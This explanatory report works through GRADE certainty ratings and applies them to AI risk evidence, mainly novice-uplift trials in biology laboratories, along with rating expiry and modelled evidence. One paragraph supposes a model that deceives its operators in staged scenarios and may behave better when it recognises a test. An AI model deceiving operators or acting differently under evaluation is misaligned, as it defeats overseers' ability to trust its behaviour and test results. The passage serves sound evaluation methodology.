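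An EFSA panel would probably object to some of the questions before it considered the width. No study could determine whether incentives were "strong" or whether one kind of system was "much harder" to build than another, and Carlsmith admits that his steps are not precise enough for proper forecasting. The question about a trillion dollars of damage comes closest to what EFSA asks for.

The calculation can also show where more work would help. Each of the four steps at 33–66% doubles the ratio between the upper and lower ends of the combined range, so research that settled any one of them would reduce that ratio from 24 to 12. The last step, at 90–99%, raises it by only a tenth, so a panel short of time could leave that step as it is.

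## How does GRADE arrive at a certainty rating?

GRADE users give a body of evidence an initial certainty rating based on the type of study, then lower or raise it for stated reasons. The fullest recent account of the method is Core GRADE, a series of seven articles on comparisons between two treatments. A group of GRADE methodologists published it in the *BMJ* in 2025 because the existing guidance had become scattered and partly out of date. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed the series and discourages modified versions of its method, but several people who wrote the series also wrote the official guidance, and the two differ little on the points below.

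### The question and its outcomes

Antibiotics often give children diarrhoea, and probiotics (live microbes taken for their health benefits) might prevent it. To find out, reviewers first put the question into PICO form, which has four parts:

- Population: children taking antibiotics
- Intervention: probiotics alongside the antibiotic
- Comparison: the antibiotic without probiotics
- Outcome: whether the child gets diarrhoea

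*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) also has reviewers consider whether the effect might differ between patient groups. The probiotics review, for example, gave separate results for children under five and older children.

An uplift trial fits the PICO form easily, with help from an AI system as the intervention, but a forecast that AI will cause a thousand deaths before 2035 does not, because it makes no comparison.

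Most treatments affect more than one outcome, and GRADE rates each one separately. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules used by Cochrane, a large publisher of medical reviews. While planning a review, reviewers list the outcomes that matter to patients and sort them into critical, important and unimportant. They report at most seven in a summary table, including harms. Trials often miss rare harms such as suicide attempts, so reviewers may have to look for them in other kinds of study. An outcome stays in the table even if no participant experienced it. For example, a review of compression stockings on long flights has a row for deaths, although none of the 2,821 participants died.

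### The starting level

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, because random allocation makes the groups alike except for chance differences. Observational studies compare people who received different treatments in ordinary life. Their results start at low certainty, because the groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome and that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for.

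Observational evidence starts at high, however, if reviewers assess the studies with ROBINS-I, a detailed questionnaire about bias, as the dental review *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity* explains. ROBINS-I already covers differences between the groups, so starting at low would lower the rating twice for the same weakness. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Core GRADE 4* that the final rating should be the same either way, and that review teams often use the questionnaire's first version incorrectly.

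Studies with no comparison group almost always end up at very low certainty, but Guyatt and colleagues allow high certainty when a harm hardly ever happens without the treatment. For example, researchers followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.64 per thousand with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per thousand with a perforated bowel. Both events are so rare over 30 days in people who have not had a colonoscopy that a control group would have added almost nothing. The same reasoning could apply to types of AI incidents that do not occur without AI, but only to harms that have already happened.

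### Five reasons for rating down

A serious problem usually costs one level, and a very serious one can cost two.

Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers designed or ran a study that could push its result away from the truth, such as patients knowing which treatment they are getting or many dropping out. Raters classify each study as low or high risk and then check how much each group contributes to the pooled result. They usually rate down if high-risk studies contribute most of it, with a cut-off somewhere between 55% and 65%. Otherwise they compare the two groups' results. If the results agree, raters use all the studies and do not rate down, because the flaws seem to have had little effect. If the results differ, they use only the low-risk studies. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that patients left hospital 1.0 day sooner and the high-risk trials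 found 4.4 days, so the reviewers relied on the 1.0-day estimate.

Inconsistency means that results differ between studies by more than chance would explain. The probiotics trials had inconsistent results for how long diarrhoea lasted. By a standard statistical estimate, 79% of the variation in those results came from real differences between the trials.

Indirectness means that what researchers studied differs enough from what the decision is about that the effect may differ too. The difference can be in any part of the PICO question, such as the patients or how researchers measured the outcome.

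Imprecision means the confidence interval is too wide to support the conclusion. Raters judge this against a threshold, such as zero effect or the smallest effect patients would care about.

Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they were positive. Reviewers can seldom check for missing studies so directly, so they suspect publication bias when all the available trials are small and manufacturers paid for most of them, or when small trials with poor results seem to be missing.

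### A summary-of-findings table

GRADE users present their results in a summary-of-findings table, with one row for each outcome. These four rows come from the probiotics table that Schünemann and colleagues reproduce. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Children (trials) | Without probiotics | With probiotics | Difference | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, under 5 | 1,474 (7) | 22.3% | 8.9% | 13.4 points lower (10.1 to 15.8 lower) | Moderate |
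| Diarrhoea, over 5 | 624 (4) | 11.2% | 9.0% | 2.2 points lower (5.3 lower to 2.4 higher) | Low |
| Side effects | 1,575 (11) | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.5 points higher (1 lower to 2 higher) | Low |
| Length of diarrhoea | 897 (5) | 4 days | 3.4 days | 0.6 days shorter (0.02 to 1.18 shorter) | Low |

In children under five, probiotics reduced the risk of diarrhoea to 0.41 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.55). If the risk without probiotics is 22.3%, the risk with them is about 9%, so roughly 13 fewer children in every hundred get diarrhoea. The certainty rating started at high and dropped one level to moderate because the researchers lost track of many of the children. Imprecision did not lower it further, since even the weakest effect in the interval would reduce the risk by about ten percentage points. In plain language, a moderate rating means that probiotics "probably"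 reduce diarrhoea in young children.

The evidence for older children had the same problem with dropouts. It also lost a level for imprecision, because there were few cases and the interval included both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. The resulting certainty was low, so the conclusion is worded as probiotics "may" reduce diarrhoea.

A rater who followed the newer Core GRADE advice might also give the evidence for under-fives a low rating. Large effects in early trials often shrink in later ones. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises an extra check when a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 30 or 40%, even if the interval looks narrow enough. Raters work out how many participants a single trial would need to detect a smaller reduction of 20 or 25%, and consider rating down if the pooled trials had fewer. With a starting risk of 22.3% and the usual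 error rates, the standard formula gives roughly 1,600 to 2,500 children, more than the 1,474 in the seven trials.

### Three reasons for rating up

A large effect is one reason to raise the rating of observational evidence that has lost no levels. Guyatt and colleagues suggest adding one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Hidden differences between the groups could explain a small effect, but rarely one that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68), which is enough to add one level.

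Another reason to raise the rating is a dose-response relationship, in which higher doses go with larger effects. This can mislead when a third factor explains the pattern. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The remaining reason is opposing bias, which applies when any bias left in the studies would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Suppose that doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still did better than the others. The drug's true benefit would then probably be larger than the studies suggest. (This case is invented.)

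The GRADE Working Group counts bias that opposes the observed result as a reason to rate certainty up, whereas Core GRADE treats it as a reason not to rate down. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians knew which patients were taking it and would have tended to blame it for those patients' symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers did not rate down for the lack of blinding.

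### What the rating refers to

GRADE certainty is the certainty that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, so raters must choose the threshold or range. Hultcrantz (2017) describes several ways to do so. A guideline panel can consider all the critical outcomes together and how much each matters. Systematic reviewers, who may not know what decision their work will inform, can use general ranges such as trivial, small, moderate and large effects.

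Core GRADE has only two thresholds, zero effect and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. Raters judge how certain they are of an important effect if the best estimate is larger than the minimal important difference, or of little or no effect if it is smaller. They then rate down for imprecision if the 95% confidence interval crosses the threshold, usually by two levels if the interval includes both important benefit and important harm.

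Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per thousand pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. (*The effect and safety of corticosteroid treatment for severe community-acquired pneumonia* (Chen, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), which pooled trials of severe pneumonia, also suggests that steroids reduce deaths.) The first three rows of the table below follow Guyatt and colleagues' example, and the last applies the same rules to a higher threshold. The ratings assume that imprecision is the only concern. The probabilities, which are not part of GRADE, come from treating the interval as a normal distribution for the true effect. This allows for chance but not for bias.

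| Threshold (deaths prevented per 1,000) | Claim | Certainty | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steroids reduce deaths | High | 99% |
| 5 | The reduction is important | High | 98% |
| 10 | The reduction is important | Moderate | 95% |
| 30 | There is little or no reduction | Moderate or low | 53% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 lowers the rating by a whole level, although the probability falls by only three percentage points. Raising it from 10 to 30 lowers the probability by 42 points but may leave the rating unchanged, because the basic rule depends only on whether the interval crosses the threshold, not on how much of the interval lies beyond it. The claim reverses when the threshold passes the best estimate, 29. Raters could write that steroids "likely" produce an important reduction in deaths if the threshold is 28, but that they "likely" produce little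 or no reduction if it is 30. A rater who thought "likely" was too strong for a probability of 53% could lower the rating by a second level and write "may".

Choosing the threshold for an important difference is a value judgement, and under GRADE that choice can change how certain the evidence appears. Some reviewers avoid this by using zero as the threshold, but then they rate only whether a treatment has any effect, which is seldom enough for a decision. Hultcrantz considers it desirable for raters to state the threshold they used. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether "high certainty" refers to an important effect or to any effect at all.

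### Low certainty and large effects

A large effect can have a low certainty rating. In the flight stockings review, passengers without stockings had average swelling scores of 6 to 9 on a ten-point scale. Scores were 4.7 points lower with stockings, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The certainty was still low because nobody had validated the scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings. The true effect could be that large, but the studies are weak evidence of its size.

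A low rating means that the evidence for a particular claim is weak, not that the effect is unlikely. A treatment may still work even if the evidence for it is weak. Confusing the two matters more for hazards than for treatments. Doctors can often keep using an older treatment while they wait for better evidence, but a regulator who took "low certainty of harm" to mean "probably harmless" would have no reason to act.

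### What four levels leave out

The stockings result and the figures for diarrhoea in older children are both rated low, but for different reasons. A larger trial would narrow the interval for the older children, but it would not fix the unvalidated scale used for the stockings result. Summary-of-findings tables give these reasons in notes, but they are lost when someone quotes only the rating.

A lost level also counts the same whatever the reason, though patient dropout and a wide interval, for example, may distort the result by very different amounts. Observational evidence that starts at low reaches the bottom of the scale after one deduction, and further flaws then do not change the rating.

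Raters must also turn matters of degree into yes/no decisions. In their paper on bias, Guyatt and colleagues describe one review team that classified a trial as high risk if it had a single serious fault, another that required two faults out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two faults reasonable and anything higher questionable. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and that nobody is ever likely to know.

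GRADE's defenders accept that certainty is a matter of degree. *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, a help page for the GRADEpro software that many raters use, describes certainty as a continuum that GRADE divides into four grades. In defence of keeping the system simple, Guyatt and colleagues report that users found extra thresholds for moderate and large effects difficult to apply, and they think the thresholds added little of importance. The table also shows the effect and its confidence interval beside the rating, so a reader who looks at the whole row can see that a poorly supported effect might be large.

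On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* question-and-answer page, a reviewer complained that GRADE's rules seemed to rate some evidence higher than it deserved. The evidence was a single trial with only a handful of events, one of them in the treated group, and a confidence interval that excluded zero effect. Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, replied that the certainty was clearly low and quite possibly very low, because the trial would fail the check on sample size and raters could deduct as many as three levels for imprecision. He added that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them, and that a rating is therefore wrong if it seems wrong to an informed rater.

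In another answer he applied the same principle in the opposite direction. If deducting two levels for imprecision would lower the rating to very low, but the evidence as a whole seemed to deserve a low rating, he suggested deducting only one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules give absurd results, but it weakens the claim that the rules produce the rating. Raters may form an overall impression first and then choose deductions that lead to it. Outsiders can still use the published reasons to challenge the result, but those reasons may not show how the raters reached it. GRADE depends on expert judgement much as EFSA's method does, although its checklists make this less obvious. Its ratings are also harder to check against later events than EFSA's probabilities, because GRADE does not specify how often claims rated "low" should turn out to be true.

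## How well does evidence from today's AI models apply to later ones?

By the time researchers publish a study of an AI model, its developer has often released a better model. GRADE calls this kind of mismatch between evidence and decision indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how raters should judge such differences, and most of its advice applies to AI. The main weakness is that a lower rating doesn't show whether the true effect is probably larger or smaller than the measured one.

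### How GRADE judges indirect evidence

Raters compare the target PICO, which is the question the decision depends on, with the studies as researchers actually carried them out. For each of the four parts, they ask how likely it is that the difference changes the effect substantially. If that is likely, they rate down, but a difference that probably doesn't matter costs nothing. Guyatt and colleagues give a rough likelihood of rating down for each part:

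| Part of the question | Example of a difference | Likelihood of rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults instead of children | Low |
| Intervention | An older version of a device | Intermediate |
| Comparison | A placebo instead of an effective existing drug | Substantial |
| Outcome | Bone density instead of fractures | High |

The type of patient seldom matters much because a treatment's relative effect, such as halving a risk, is usually similar in different groups. Outcomes matter most because many studies measure a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome patients care about, and treatments that improve a surrogate often fail to improve the real outcome. Raters deduct more when the two are less closely linked. If the question is whether a drug prevents fractures in people with kidney failure, raters deduct two levels for evidence about calcium and phosphate, but may deduct only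 one for evidence about bone density.

Even strong evidence can become indirect. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the protein that the antibodies attach to, and the drugs worked much less well against it in laboratory tests. Although nobody had tried them on patients with the new variant, the guideline panel concluded that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and that the drugs were very unlikely to work, and recommended against them.

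In another case, reviewers had no need to rate down the evidence. They were comparing two kidney cancer drugs, sunitinib and interferon-alfa, in trials that let patients switch to sunitinib or a similar drug if interferon-alfa failed. These trials give only indirect evidence of how the drugs compare without switching. But switching could only have helped the interferon-alfa group, and patients who started on sunitinib still did better. Sunitinib's advantage would have been larger without switching, so the reviewers could safely conclude that it is the better drug.

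Guyatt and colleagues also warn against ignoring indirect evidence. For example, guideline panels sometimes say there is no evidence about children when they could have used studies of adults. Similarly, assessors of a new AI model nearly always have studies of older models to draw on.

### The four parts of a question about AI

The intervention in a study of AI includes more than the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, meaning a particular AI system, group of people, task and setting. The configuration also includes safeguards. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, safeguards can lower participants' performance because a model may refuse to answer. Access to several models can raise performance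 because people can ask one model to check another's work.

Medical guideline panels have had a similar problem with glucose monitors for diabetes, which have improved quickly since the late 1990s. The panels had to either exclude studies of obsolete monitors or include those studies with a lower rating. For AI, excluding every study of an obsolete model could leave assessors with almost no evidence.

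The population is the people who use the model or, in an experiment on the model's own behaviour, the situations that researchers put it in. In uplift trials, how well people use the model matters as well as who they are. In a trial of bowel cancer screening, inviting people for a colonoscopy reduced their risk of cancer by 18%, but many of those invited did not have one. Among Norwegians who did, the estimated reduction was 45%. A health ministry planning a programme needs the 18% figure, while a patient deciding whether to attend needs the 45%. Similarly, the average effect of giving people an AI model may be much smaller than its effect on those who learn to use it well. The larger effect is more relevant if the worry is one determined attacker.

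The right comparison depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A trial that compares AI with internet search shows how much AI helps someone who doesn't already have it. A company about to release a new model may instead want to know how much it adds to the models people already have. The new model could be much more helpful than a search engine but barely more helpful than its predecessor.

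The choice of which outcome to measure causes the most trouble, as it does in medicine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A trial of hands-on laboratory work found no such improvement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the models in Zhang's experiment. Participants in the laboratory trial had models from the same generation, so the tasks probably explain more of the difference in results than the models do.

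Scores on written tests are even further from practice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55–61%. The novices seem to have fallen well short of what AI could do by itself, although the models tested alone may have been newer.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

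*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled the work of producing a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

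Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), but so few people finished that this is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

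Other results favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) They also estimated an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

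### What the trial supports about late 2026

Suppose a panel wants to know whether the leading models of late 2026 at least double novices' chances of completing the core tasks, compared with using the internet alone. Doubling is only an example, because researchers have not agreed on how much uplift would be important. A relative threshold makes sense for a rare and dangerous skill because doubling the success rate doubles the number of people who have the skill, even if the rate rises by only a few percentage points.

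The trial's best estimate is below the threshold, so under Core GRADE the claim to rate is that these models do not double the chance of success. The evidence starts at high certainty because the trial was randomised. Bias need not lower the rating, because although participants knew which group they were in, the staff who assessed their work did not, and the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions were counted as failures whichever group they were in.

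The evidence drops two levels for imprecision under Guyatt and colleagues' rule, because the confidence interval includes both a doubling of the success rate and a fall to a quarter of it. The result also depends on nine people. If two more had finished with AI, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18.

For indirectness, the panel goes through the parts of the question:

- *Population.* Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. An attacker might be more motivated, but the claim is about novices in general, and exploratory comparisons found no subgroup with a clearly different effect. These comparisons covered only one task, so they are weak reassurance. The panel deducts nothing. For a claim about experts it would have to deduct at least one level.
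- *Intervention.* The models were more than a year old by late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' conversations with the models and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also coped worse with poorly written requests. The effect may well have changed, which costs one level.
- *Comparison.* Both the trial and the claim compare AI with the internet alone, so there is nothing to deduct. If the claim were about the extra help from a new model, the trial would be much less direct.
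- *Outcome.* The claim is about completing the same tasks, so the panel deducts nothing here either.

The rating therefore falls from high to low because of imprecision, and from low to very low because of the age of the models. The same claim about models from mid-2025 would have low certainty.

The evidence would be much less direct for a claim about real attacks. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. A panel might deduct two levels for this, but the rating would stay at "very low", which is GRADE's lowest level.

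Other reasonable choices give different ratings. The interval around the pooled estimate of 1.42 includes a doubling but not a halving, so a panel might deduct one level for imprecision instead of two. Together with the level deducted for older models, that would make the certainty low. However, the estimate comes from an unplanned analysis and is about success at a typical single task. A panel interested in the whole sequence could deduct another level for that.

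The choice of threshold matters even more. In a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by the ends of the confidence interval gives a success rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%, a rise of at most 11 points. The interval excludes a 15-point rise, so the basic rule would deduct nothing for imprecision, and the claim that late-2026 models raise success by less than 15 points would have moderate certainty. Few raters would be comfortable with that rating, given only nine successes.

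### Ratings do not show the direction of the error

Newer models probably help novices more than the tested ones did, but the panel cannot tell from the very low rating that its claim is more likely to understate that help than to overstate it. The rating also leaves the estimate unchanged, so someone who needs a working figure may use 0.79, or 1.42 for a single task, although there is good reason to think both are too low for later models.

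Staged experiments on model behaviour may err in the opposite direction. Suppose a model deceives its operators in 30% of runs of an invented scenario. Researchers often look for scenarios that produce the behaviour they are worried about, so deception in ordinary use is probably much rarer than 30%. It could be more common, though, if the model recognises the test and behaves better in it. A panel interested in ordinary use would deduct a level for the difference in setting, just as it deducted one for the older models in the laboratory trial. The two deductions would look the same in the ratings, even though the experiment probably overstates the hazard and the trial probably understates it.

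GRADE users sometimes take the direction of an error into account. The reviewers of the kidney cancer drugs did not need to rate down because the error worked against their conclusion. Guyatt and colleagues also describe a review of burosumab, a drug for an inherited bone disease. The reviewers wanted to compare it with standard treatment, but the only trial compared it with a placebo. They treated the trial's result as the largest advantage the drug could have over standard treatment, and rated the evidence down once.

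By the same reasoning, a study of older models can support a claim that AI helps by at least some amount, even when it is poor evidence that AI helps by no more than that. One such claim is that late-2026 models at least double novices' accuracy on Zhang's computer tasks. The whole confidence interval lies above a doubling, so imprecision is not a reason to rate down the evidence for this claim. The age of the models is not a reason either, because newer models would probably help more.

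This asymmetry has exceptions. A newer model may have stricter safeguards, or people without AI may improve. Either would reduce the ratio between the groups. Newer models are also not always much better at the task. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology, and no distinct jump, between earlier models and OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026.

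GRADE, however, makes only limited use of the direction of an expected error. A claim can avoid losing a level if correcting the error would strengthen it. If correcting the error would weaken the claim, the rating falls, and the expected direction is recorded only if someone adds a note. EFSA's experts would instead shift their probability, and toxicologists who extrapolate from animals to people divide the tested dose by a factor, which makes the result more cautious.

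A panel could fix part of this by always stating, beside the rating, the expected direction and the evidence for it. For the laboratory trial, it might write "very low certainty; later models probably help more". Records of what participants did are a good source for such a statement. By reading conversations, Rodriguez and colleagues found mistakes by the models that a table of successes and failures would not have revealed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot study, recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and says formal tests of whether uplift occurred are of little use.

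Stating how large the change might be is harder. GRADE users sometimes assume a number for how much a change in a surrogate would affect the real outcome, then calculate the result. Guyatt and colleagues leave this out of Core GRADE because they expect it to add little. It may be more useful for AI, where the gaps between evidence and decision are wider. Forecasters have already tried something similar. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. After they learned the trial's results, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

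Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it. This raised their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. They judged, then, that a fivefold increase in the surrogate, laboratory success, would roughly double the risk of such an outbreak.

These forecasts give a direction and size, which a GRADE rating does not, but they may be inaccurate. Before seeing the results, the same group expected 27% to succeed with AI, and only 5.2% did. The later predictions may be too low, because respondents did not know about the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues later found. A panel that used the forecasts would still need to say how much it trusted them.

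### How quickly a rating expires

A drug's chemistry stays the same, so a rating can remain valid for years unless the disease or the alternatives change, as happened with the covid antibodies. Ratings of AI evidence can be out of date when they appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. According to METR, companies released four leading models while the trial was running. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-participant trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the models it tested were also soon out of date.

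Nobody knows exactly how quickly evidence from AI models goes out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and by May two new models had exceeded that faster trend.

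Over the 15 months from August 2025 to November 2026, task length would grow about fourfold at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. Neither figure measures how much more a model would help a novice in a laboratory, and progress in biology may be slower. But a panel that used the eight-month estimate in November 2025 to set an expiry date would probably have set it too late for cybersecurity.

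A rating can also go out of date without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models already on the market respond to the same biology questions over time. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. A rating should therefore record the test date as well as the model.

Having ratings expire after a fixed period, such as six months, would be simple but arbitrary. An alternative is to review a rating when cheaper evidence suggests that the effect has changed, as the covid panel did when laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer worked well. For AI, that evidence could come from a standard set of test questions that developers run on every new model. In the post for METR, the trial's researcher proposes combining such tests with full trials about twice a year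 to check whether the tests still predict what people can do. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later reveals a problem, which it cannot do once it has let people download the model.

Repeating the same trial with successive models would also let raters measure how the effect changes and extrapolate to newer models. With evidence only from older models, they can only argue about how newer ones might differ. Existing studies are too different to support such an extrapolation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial of Claude 3 that found no significant uplift and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53, but the studies also used different methods, so better models may not explain the whole increase. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of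 four more than a year, although the researcher expects later ones to be quicker.

The trial's 6.6% success rate without AI depends on the participants and the tasks, so it should remain useful for longer than the comparison with mid-2025 models. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how much novices could do on their own, and the median virologist in the forecasting survey predicted 30%.

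## How certain is a result that comes from a simulation or decision model?

No uplift trial can measure how much damage real attackers will do with AI, so analysts calculate it from test scores, past incidents and expert judgement. Medicine has the same difficulty with effects that take decades to appear or that researchers could not ethically test. Results calculated this way are called modelled evidence, and *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, explains how to rate their certainty. A modelled result is no more certain than its least certain important input, and its certainty also depends on whether the model is sound.

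A model can be as simple as multiplying a child's risk of diarrhoea by the relative effect of probiotics. Other models, such as simulations of epidemics, have dozens of equations.

### Building, adapting or combining models

Brozek and colleagues advise researchers to start by describing the ideal model for their question, including the population, the interventions, the outcomes and how these are related. Otherwise they may build whatever the available data happen to allow. They then have three options:

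- *Build a new model.* This usually fits the question best, but it takes skill, time and money. It also requires enough knowledge of the problem to improve on existing models.
- *Use or adapt an existing model.* This is quicker, but the owners may not share the model, or may have documented it too poorly for anyone else to change it.
- *Use several existing models.* This makes sense when nobody knows enough to say which is best, because choosing the one that looks best could lead to a wrong decision.

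### How GRADE rates a model's results

The same five reasons for rating down apply to models. Risk of bias has two parts, the credibility of the model and the certainty of its inputs. Credibility depends on the model's structure and assumptions, and on how well its developers have checked it against data. Raters assess each body of input data in the usual GRADE way, and the lowest rating among the inputs that matter limits the inputs' overall rating.

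Researchers find out which inputs matter by sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how far the result moves. Suppose a model of a new vaccine combines strong trial data on the vaccine with a poor estimate of how often people meet. If a different estimate would reverse the conclusion, the inputs get a low rating. If it would hardly change the result, raters can ignore the weakness. (This case is invented.)

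The other four reasons work as follows:

- *Indirectness.* Raters compare the inputs with those the ideal model would use, and the results with what the decision is about. For example, a model of birth defects may assume short exposure to a chemical when the question is about years of exposure.
- *Inconsistency.* With one model, the problem is conflicting studies behind an input. With several, it is unexplained differences between their results that are large enough to change the conclusion.
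- *Imprecision.* Raters look at how much the result varies when the inputs vary within their plausible ranges.
- *Publication bias.* Researchers may have built relevant models and never published them.

The guidance from Brozek and colleagues is only an outline that does not settle how to combine judgements about bias or indirectness across several models, or give a fixed starting level of certainty. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for the European Commission, started from the lowest certainty among the main inputs. *Developing WHO guidelines*, advice for the World Health Organization, says that modellers should not be the only people who judge a model's credibility.

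### Six models of breast cancer screening

From 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 50 to 74. It left the decision to start earlier to women and their doctors. Its 2024 *Final Recommendation Statement* extended the advice to all women from the age of 40.

Trials could not compare dozens of screening schedules over whole lifetimes, so the panel commissioned simulations. In *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies*, Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues compared 36 schedules using six models from different research centres. They simulated American women born in 1980 and assumed that every woman attended every screening. The table shows the effect of starting screening at 40 instead of 50, with a three-dimensional mammogram every two years until 74.

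| Additional outcomes per 1,000 women | Median of the six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths prevented | 1.3 | 0.9–3.2 |
| False alarms | 503 | 493–506 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 65 | 62–66 |
| Cancers that would never have come to light without screening | 2 | 0–4 |

The six models agree closely on false alarms, where the highest result is less than 3% above the lowest. This is probably because they all use the same data on how often mammograms give false alarms, so they are doing almost the same calculation. Their results for deaths prevented vary much more, and the highest is more than three times the lowest. Those results also depend on how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms and how much early detection improves survival, which the teams modelled in different ways.

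The teams share inputs so that any differences in their results must come from the models themselves. Different models sometimes gave widely different results that were hard to reconcile, according to *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*, a notice about funding for their network.

Agreement between the six models therefore shows that a conclusion does not depend on the choices that differ between them, but not that their shared data are right. If those data exaggerated how many cancers mammograms find, all six models would probably exaggerate the benefit. Even the agreement that earlier screening saves lives is partly built in, because finding a cancer early can improve the outcome in every model. Brozek and colleagues warn against counting one model as several when different researchers have run it with different inputs. Running different models with the same inputs raises a milder form of the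 same problem.

The range of 0.9 to 3.2 deaths covers one result from each model and leaves out most of the uncertainty in the shared data, so it is not a confidence interval either. Even within this range, starting at 40 could cause about 560 additional false alarms for each death prevented (if it prevents 0.9 deaths) or about 160 (if it prevents 3.2).

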